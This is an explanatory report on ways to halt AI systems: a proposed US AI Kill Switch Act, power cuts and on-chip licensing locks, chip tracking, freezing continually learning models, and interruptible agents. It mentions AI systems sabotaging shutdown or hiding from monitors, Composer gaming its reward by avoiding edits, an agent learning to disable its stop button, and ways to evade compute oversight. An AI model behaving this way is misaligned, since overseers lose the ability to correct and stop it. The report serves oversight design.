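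The bill would apply to a company that operates a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

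Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or going back to an earlier version. It would also have to weigh the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure.

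DHS could order such measures once it had determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
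- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so DHS could act before a disaster. It could not act on a forecast of danger alone, because an incident would have to occur first.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and failing to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At $20 million a day, the penalties would equal the qualifying revenue of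 the smallest covered company after 25 days. Companies would have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

### Whether the bill reaches a model in training

The bill does not mention stopping a training run, so whether DHS could stop one under it would depend on how a court reads three parts of the text.

The bill defines a covered system only by its development cost, whether or not it has been released, but a covered company must offer "such technology" to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes this to mean that only systems offered to others are covered, which is the natural reading. A government lawyer could argue that OpenAI qualifies through the models it sells, and that the incident provisions then apply to any sufficiently expensive system it operates. The phrase "an earlier version of such technology" gives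 this argument some support because it treats successive versions as one technology. Even then, a new pre-training run would not be covered until its computing costs passed $100 million, though an RL run on an expensive base model would be covered from its first step.

The second difficulty is that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach occurred during an internal evaluation, and the model involved was unreleased. For both reasons, the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. One could argue that a test stops being a test when it affects another company's computers, but the bill does not settle this. The September incident is different because it happened in training. A training task is meant to improve the model, while the bill defines red-teaming as a search for a system's flaws.

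| Case | Does the bill cover the system? | Does the bill cover the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| July: unreleased model in an internal evaluation | Doubtful | Probably not |
| September: model in a training run | Doubtful | Possibly, as a loss of control |
| Training run in which nothing has gone wrong | Doubtful | No |

An order under the bill to stop inference would halt RL training, which needs the model to produce attempts, but pre-training could continue. An order to "shut down such technology" would be broader, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of its activity). These are enough to preserve a finished model, but resuming an interrupted training run exactly would also require the rest of the checkpoint, which the bill doesn't cover. The drafters evidently had released models in mind.

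DHS could fix some of this when it updates the definitions, for instance by including unreleased models. But it can update only the terms for companies and systems. The exception for testing is part of the definition of an incident, which Congress would have to change.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That wording explicitly covers development and does not require an earlier incident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would go further by permanently banning the development of "superintelligence", by which they mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance.

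### Objections, replies and prospects

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warns that developers may find a kill switch difficult to build, and that the Act's revenue threshold would probably limit the law to major developers and system builders. The narrow scope is partly deliberate, since the bill requires DHS to consider the burden on small businesses. But a company could train a very capable model and stay outside the law until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

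Trump has suggested that any strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

The sponsors reply that the bill would let development continue. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The office also stressed that the government's response would match the severity of the incident. Lieu rejects the call for patience. In an August interview that his office republished, he argued for passing the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. This is a good argument for some law but a weaker one for this bill as written, because the best-known of those hacks came out of a test.

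The bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted to pass it in the remaining weeks of the session. If the House does not act before 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where conditions may suit them better. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but add that the party has not yet decided how to handle AI.

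The FRONTIER Act has also moved slowly. Akul Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. The main dispute is over state laws, many of which the original version would override. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one, but there was still no bill text a week later. Lieu has said he would reject any bill that prevents states from going beyond the federal standard, and he is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

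## Shutting off training through chips and data centres

The AI Kill Switch Act would rely on a developer's staff to carry out a shutdown order. An outsider who doesn't want to depend on them could target the electricity or the chips that every training run needs. Governments can already cut off electricity. Chips that need permission to keep working exist only as designs, and Congress is still debating a milder law that would make exporters keep track of where their chips are.

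### Cutting the power

A large data centre draws its electricity through a few metered connections, which a grid operator can disconnect. If the site has its own generators, someone has to switch those off too. The run then loses any progress made since its last checkpoint. A government that wants to preserve that progress can allow a few minutes for one more save before the power is cut. The cut stops the run permanently only if the power stays off and whoever holds the checkpoint cannot continue on other chips.

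Cutting power to particular servers spares the site's other users, but losing one server stalls a job only until the software brings in a spare. On Lablup's cluster, the job needed 60 of 63 servers, so cutting off four would have prevented a restart until engineers set the job up for fewer machines. An effective order therefore has to cover all the servers in a job plus its spares. If the developer rents them, the cloud provider knows which ones they are. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware, Ansari (2026) notes that providers already record which chips a customer uses, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Those records don't cover chips that a company runs in its own buildings.

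A complete shutdown is easy to verify, because the meter reading falls to almost nothing. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A partial shutdown, in which a site stops training but continues other work, is much harder to check. The training of BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average, within the range of an ordinary large building. A run on 100,000 GPUs would draw about 100 MW if each chip and its cooling took 1 kW. Nobody could hide that much, but inspectors cannot tell training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

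Software can detect AI training by combining power readings with network traffic and chip activity. In tests on computing jobs whose owners were not trying to hide anything, it identified training with 95% accuracy. An inspector would still have many false alarms to check. If a site runs 2,000 jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 19 of the training runs and 99 other jobs, leaving the inspector 118 to sort through. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software remains when users disguise their work.

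### Offline licensing

Power cuts are no use against chips whose location nobody knows. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip without an internet connection. His design therefore works like the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip stops unless permission keeps arriving. The method is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection: its owner can carry the messages back and forth. One cycle works as follows:

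1. When the chip is switched on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't do useful work.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, which is 128 bits long. The owner passes it to the licensing authority, for example a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so an attacker who reads it gains nothing.
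5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the chip stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips that each need 1,000 licences twice a day would use 3.65 × 10¹² licences in five years. Since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is around 10⁻²⁶. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in multiplication, but the risk is negligible either way.)

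If a licence adds L operations and the chip performs r operations a second, the licence lasts L/r seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a day's work needs an allowance of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. An idle chip doesn't use its allowance, so an owner can save some and keep working for longer than the authority expects. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so a stolen chip won't work once the thief has unplugged it. The reset also means that an honest owner needs new licences for every chip after a power failure. Lablup had a mild version of this problem when lapsed GPU licences blocked its automatic restarts for hours.

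A chip could also slow down when its licence expires instead of stopping, though Petrie's design has no such mode. At 1% of normal speed, a run with 50 days left would take almost 14 years, but the owner could still copy out a checkpoint or do small jobs. Whether the chip stops or slows down, an expired licence affects everything it does, including answering customers' questions with a finished model. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or kinds of work, which would come closer to stopping only training.

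### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's design spreads thousands of independent security blocks across a chip, so that breaking one does not unlock the whole chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but necessary task, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip, and stops doing so when its allowance runs out. A block needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

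To unlock such a chip, an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attack works on any one block 99% of the time and must defeat 1,000 blocks, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, which would not be true if they shared a design flaw that let the same attack defeat them all.

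Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip. Some blocks would use a counter instead of random numbers, since it is hard to verify that a random-number generator is trustworthy. Others would share a secret key with the authority, because quantum computers may one day break common public-key methods. A third kind would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain 50 that the block chooses at random. After about 100 licences, or five years of use, somebody who had recorded them all might know half the bits. Even then, forging the next licence would take about a year of guessing at one attempt a second.

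Petrie wants the design to withstand a billion-dollar secret project that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government with physical access to the chips is a more ambitious goal. All of this analysis is theoretical, and nobody has attacked a real chip of this kind.

Ansari compares the design with two others. One puts all the checks in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks but is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down. The other adapts the H100's existing performance counters. It would be the cheapest and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging. Ansari also argues that chips could meet a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose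 inspectors rely on seals that reveal tampering, and should not be required to have perfect protection.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and lost connections

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can sign unlimited licences, so the blocks no longer restrict anything. The authority can't easily recover, because the public key is built into the circuits and nobody can change it on existing chips. Petrie proposes storing private keys in specialised secure hardware, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips.

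Destroying the keys would have the opposite effect. Once the remaining allowances ran out, no one could issue new ones, and the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie's remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places. The two dangers pull in different directions, however, as a simple calculation for five keys without backups shows:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Keys a saboteur must destroy |
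|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures gives moderate protection against both. Backups make destruction harder but give thieves more places to look.

Chips also stop if they lose contact with the authority for too long. Petrie would make licences last for days and keep backup channels ready, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. But with week-long licences, a run could continue for up to a week after the authority refused to renew, whereas OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts. Offline licensing is therefore better suited to enforcing a standing ban than to stopping a run in an emergency.

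A shut-off mechanism is a target for sabotage. Dividing a chip into many locked blocks makes it hard to unlock but also easier to disable, since each block performs a necessary task and a failure in a few of them may be enough. Accidental failures could also disable chips. In a cluster of 16,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, if one licence renewal in a million failed, 16 blocks would lock at every renewal, and any of them could stall a run that needs all its chips. The chip would also have to stop cleanly. Petrie notes that a broken part makes the overall computation faulty, so a block that locked in the middle of a step might corrupt the run instead of halting it.

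Sabotaging the authority would do far more damage. An attacker who destroyed the authority's keys or cut its connections could stop every chip that depended on it, in many companies and countries at once, without going near a data centre. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that successful attacks on AI hardware could cause serious disruption if essential services come to rely on AI. Petrie's security goals include preventing attackers from misusing the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results. He recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. These checks would help against a compromised factory but wouldn't protect the authority's systems.

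### How close the technology is

In a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute survey of halting methods, Barnett and colleagues rated on-chip mechanisms low in technological readiness because no functional prototypes existed, according to Ansari. Ansari's own ratings, from April 2026, use a more detailed scale. "Near term" means that a method needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

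| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Finding large sites by their power use | Deployable now |
| Recognising training when users cooperate | Deployable now |
| Recognising training when users disguise it | Near term |
| Identity checks on customers who rent many chips | Near term |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D |

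The methods at the top of the table only provide information, so a government still has to send somebody to stop the run. Offline licensing in Petrie's form depends on the method in the last row, because the chip has to count how much of its allowance it has used. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If a company had started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

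Most of the deployment time goes into replacing chips that companies have already sold. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If this growth continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would provide 19% of the total after two years and less than 4% after four. But their share would fall only because the total grows. Apart from those that wear out, the old chips would remain, and together they could still train any model they can train today.

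For the meantime, Petrie mainly suggests his earlier design for offline licensing, which puts the check in firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) and uses security hardware that chips already have. It could be ready much sooner but is easier to defeat by physical attack. Owners of chips already in use would also have to install an update that restricts those chips. A government that can't count on owners to do this has to find the old chips and control the buildings they are in.

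### Training spread over many small sites

Controlling data centres works best when training needs a few very large ones. It usually does, because chips must exchange data over extremely fast links at every step. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using these links as a point of control. If they were encrypted, the hardware could show which chips were working together and limit how many could be connected. Such a limit would block large training runs but still allow each chip to be used for smaller jobs.

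But developers can reduce the amount of communication. In one family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their weights. Sending the 758 GB of weights in *K2-Horizon* at every 20-second step would require about 38 GB a second. Sending them once every 500 steps, or about every 2 hours and 47 minutes, would require 0.076 GB a second, which a good commercial internet connection can carry. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, but a developer that can't use one large site may accept this.

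A small site draws less power and attracts less attention than a large one. Ansari adds that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers, and that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among others. One proposal would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at some fraction of a legal limit. If the limit is a million chip-hours and a developer rents 100,000 from each of ten providers, each provider sees only 10% of the limit. Competing companies, perhaps in different countries, would therefore have to report to a single body that adds up the figures.

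Offline licensing would avoid this difficulty, because chips in a hundred small buildings would need licences just as chips in one large building would, and the authority could count the requests. This is probably the best argument for building the technology despite its risks, but it applies only to chips that have the licensing mechanism.

### Locating a chip

Locating a chip requires much less than stopping it, and technology for locating chips is already in use. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for data centres, in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends measurements to an Nvidia cloud service. The program can only read data, so it can't switch a chip off. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically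 that the hardware is genuine.

The tool estimates location partly from the delay of messages, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. The principle is simple. If a server at a known place sends a signal and the answer returns after a time t, the chip can be at most

d = c·t/2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, and in practice closer, because signals travel more slowly through cables. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since a busy network also causes delays. No answer at all could mean that the chip has been smuggled, has broken down or is switched off.

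On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, and would check sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. For comparison, Lau and colleagues report that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalties for providers that fail to comply. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing any.

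Nvidia made the announcement under pressure from Congress. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he denied that the company had knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track.

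### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips. Members of the House introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. It was still not law on 4 December. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

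Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a regular inspection, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check using signals to a trusted server. Commerce could not use the section to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the chip. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and other conditions were met.

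The amendment excludes chips inside the United States, so it would give the government no power over training in American data centres. Abroad, it would reveal a diverted chip but not stop it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would bring something like offline licensing into US law for the first time.

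### The dispute over remote disabling

The political objection to remote disabling is that buyers won't trust chips that a foreign government can switch off. A hospital or ministry outside the United States might fear losing its computers in a trade dispute, or because someone had broken into the American system, and buy from another country. The chip industry already raises this objection against location checks. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips and called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

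Location checks now look more feasible than has been claimed. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but Nvidia's tool now does much of what the bill would require.

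The security concern is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a version of the bill that would also have Commerce assess mechanisms for slowing chips down or shutting them off. Supporters answer that the bill no longer leads toward such mechanisms. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a clause that it says keeps the required mechanisms from affecting how chips work.

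The clause in Huizenga's amendment is weaker than that. It states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a chip outside a permitted area), but it doesn't expressly forbid Commerce from requiring one. Another part tells Commerce to study ways to prevent unauthorised use and lets it require "enhanced" mechanisms later. A court might well find that Commerce could not use this part to impose a kill switch, but the text doesn't give foreign buyers certainty about that.

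Supporters of remote disabling reply that it could make trade freer. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the United States could locate and deactivate smuggled chips, it would have less reason to extend export bans to the countries that smugglers pass through, so companies there could keep buying chips. They concede that the government would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before it relaxed existing controls, and no mechanism has yet earned that confidence.

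Sharing control might reassure buyers more. Petrie suggests that chips could need approval from several independent parties to receive a licence. The number of signatures required would then determine who could stop the chips. If five countries each held a key and every licence needed all five signatures, any one country could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If three signatures were enough, no country could do so alone, but it would take three refusals to halt a dangerous run.

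## Freezing a system that keeps learning after release

Developers of language models usually don't change a version's weights after releasing it. For a few products, however, they keep training on users' reactions and replace the weights several times a day. These developers can stop the training without withdrawing the product, but they have to choose which part of the process to stop, and the product's behaviour may keep changing after the weights are fixed.

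### How the update loop works

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, runs a loop of this kind for Composer, a language model that writes and edits software. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described it in March 2026:

1. Collection: people work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond. One cycle gathers billions of tokens.
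2. Filtering and scoring: software turns the responses into rewards and decides which examples to use.
3. Training: the developers compute how to adjust all the weights and apply the update.
4. Testing: they run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. Release: if the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

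A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and made dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. These figures come from Cursor itself and cover one version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a newer version, Composer 2.5, which starts from an openly released model from another developer, Moonshot.

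Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

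0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion pays off only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer.

Frequent releases are part of Tab's training method. Tab learns by policy gradients, a technique that makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the model itself.) The calculation is correct only for actions that the current model chose. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new model to collect fresh, "on-policy" data. Releasing the model and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

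### Where to freeze the loop

A developer can interrupt the loop at any stage, with different results:

| What the developer stops | What continues | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Training on feedback already in storage | The weights can still change |
| Training | Use of the current version, and collection | Feedback piles up unused |
| Release | Collection and training | The version in training drifts away from the one in use |

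Stopping the training step is the cleanest choice because the version in use stays the same, so feedback collected during the freeze still describes the model that the next update will start from. Stopping only the releases protects users just as quickly, but at five hours a cycle, about 33 updates would accumulate during a one-week hold. The later updates would all rely on feedback about an older version than the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that such off-policy training increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

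A freeze also preserves whatever is wrong with the current version. If a group of users has already submitted poisoned feedback, the developer also needs a rollback, and if a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks, about 67 newer versions will have followed it. Tests before release catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Developers could sensibly add an automatic freeze that triggers whenever a measure such as the editing rate leaves its normal range. Staff could then review the cause while users carry on with the last version.

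### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

A model's answer depends on its weights, the user's request and any information the system keeps between requests. Freezing the weights does not stop that stored information from changing, so the answer to the same request can still change.

Some assistants store notes about a user and add them to later requests, so a false note can affect answers for months even though training has stopped. Similarly, if a company's assistant looks up the refund policy before it answers, anyone who can edit the policy document can change the answer.

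Small components around the model can also respond to use. Jain recounts how Parth Thakkar examined GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, in 2022 and found a separate filter that computed a score from 11 facts, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Two programmers with the same model and code could therefore see different behaviour because only one of them had accepted the previous suggestion.

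Running statistics are easier to overlook because they sit inside the model. Some neural networks rescale each signal by subtracting a running average μ (mu), which they update from recent inputs, for example by

new μ = 0.9μ + 0.1 × (average of the latest batch)

If μ starts at 10 and the inputs shift to an average of 14, μ reaches about 12.6 after ten batches. A signal of 14 was 4 above the average and is now only 1.4 above it, so later layers produce different outputs even though their weights are the same. Common software handles these averages separately from the weights, so an engineer who freezes the weights has to freeze the averages too. Most language models rescale signals without running averages, so the problem mainly affects image models and similar systems.

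Freezing behaviour completely would therefore mean fixing the memories, documents, filters and settings along with the weights. This is rarely practical, because an assistant with a frozen set of documents soon gives outdated answers. It is easier to log which version of each component contributed to each answer. Investigators can then find out what changed, although logging doesn't prevent the change.

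### Tay

The best-known system to fail while learning in public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks, and later it produced offensive posts of its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). A company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Microsoft took Tay offline the same week, and its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

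Only part of the Tay episode supports the common claim that it proves learning from the public is dangerous. Tay could have repeated users' words even with frozen weights. The posts it composed itself are better evidence, though they could have come from stored conversations instead of altered weights. By the time Microsoft reacted, freezing Tay would have kept the offensive behaviour in place. The company had to either restore an earlier version or shut Tay down completely, and it chose to shut it down.

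Cursor safeguards its training loop with a test before each release. The loop also learns from what programmers do with the code as well as from what they type, so a large number of users would have to accept bad code to corrupt it. But the company describes testing for a loss of quality, which might not reveal a small, deliberate change.

### Rules for medical devices

Systems that keep learning are particularly hard to regulate because the version in use may no longer be the one that regulators approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans, in which the maker of a medical device describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022.

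A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first lists the specific changes planned. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, measure its performance and distribute the update, with criteria for success fixed in advance. The third weighs the changes' benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure.

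The guidance covers both manual changes and automatic changes made by software, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Automatic changes are harder to review. In a webinar transcribed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff suggested that makers set clear boundaries for automatic changes. They also want a plan to state whether a change will apply to every device or only locally. Local learning complicates a freeze. If 200 hospitals each have a device that adapts to their own patients, freezing them all preserves 200 different models, and a fault may exist in only some of them.

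One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software for speed, as long as accuracy stays above a fixed level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. If the maker also wants to change the dose of the drug used with the system, it has to apply again, because dose changes aren't in the plan.

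A maker who departs from the plan will probably need a new authorisation. But the FDA does not count skipping a planned change as a departure, so a maker can stop the updates at any time without breaking the plan. Returning to an older version is less simple, and a careful maker would include it in the update procedures. Plans are optional, and a maker without one can apply separately for each significant change.

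### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach in Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains.

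Suppose a bank's system rejects most applicants from one district. The bank never learns whether those people would have repaid, so its new data contain almost no evidence against the system's judgement, and retraining may reinforce it. A freeze would stop the bias from growing but would not remove it. The bank might have to lend to some applicants the system would reject, to find out whether it is wrong.

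Article 15 doesn't require approval of each update or a way to freeze the learning. Articles 43 and 14 come closer. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plans. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interrupt its operation, for instance with a stop button, but a provider could comply and still have no quick way to stop the training alone. A coding assistant like Composer would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

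### What an interruption teaches

Pressing a stop button can also change a system's later behavior if the system learns from what happens when it is stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot and carries it inside, so it earns 0. The designers want the robot to go outside, because they don't consider the rain part of its task. But a robot that averages over its experience will learn that going outside earns only 0.5 and will stay inside. It would also have a reason to disable the button if it could.

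Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values Q(s,a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·target

Here α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The methods differ only in the target:

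- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

The reward just received is r, and γ (gamma) discounts future rewards. In the example, γ can be 1. The robot gets no reward for going outside. Once outside, it can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0. An interruption forces it to stop.

Suppose both learners currently value going outside at 0.8, α is 0.1, and a person interrupts the next trip. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, which is carrying, so its new estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. Sarsa uses the forced stop, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. Over many trips, the estimates settle as follows:

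| Learning rule | Value of going outside | Value of staying inside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.6 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay inside |
| Modified Sarsa | 1 | 0.6 | Go outside |

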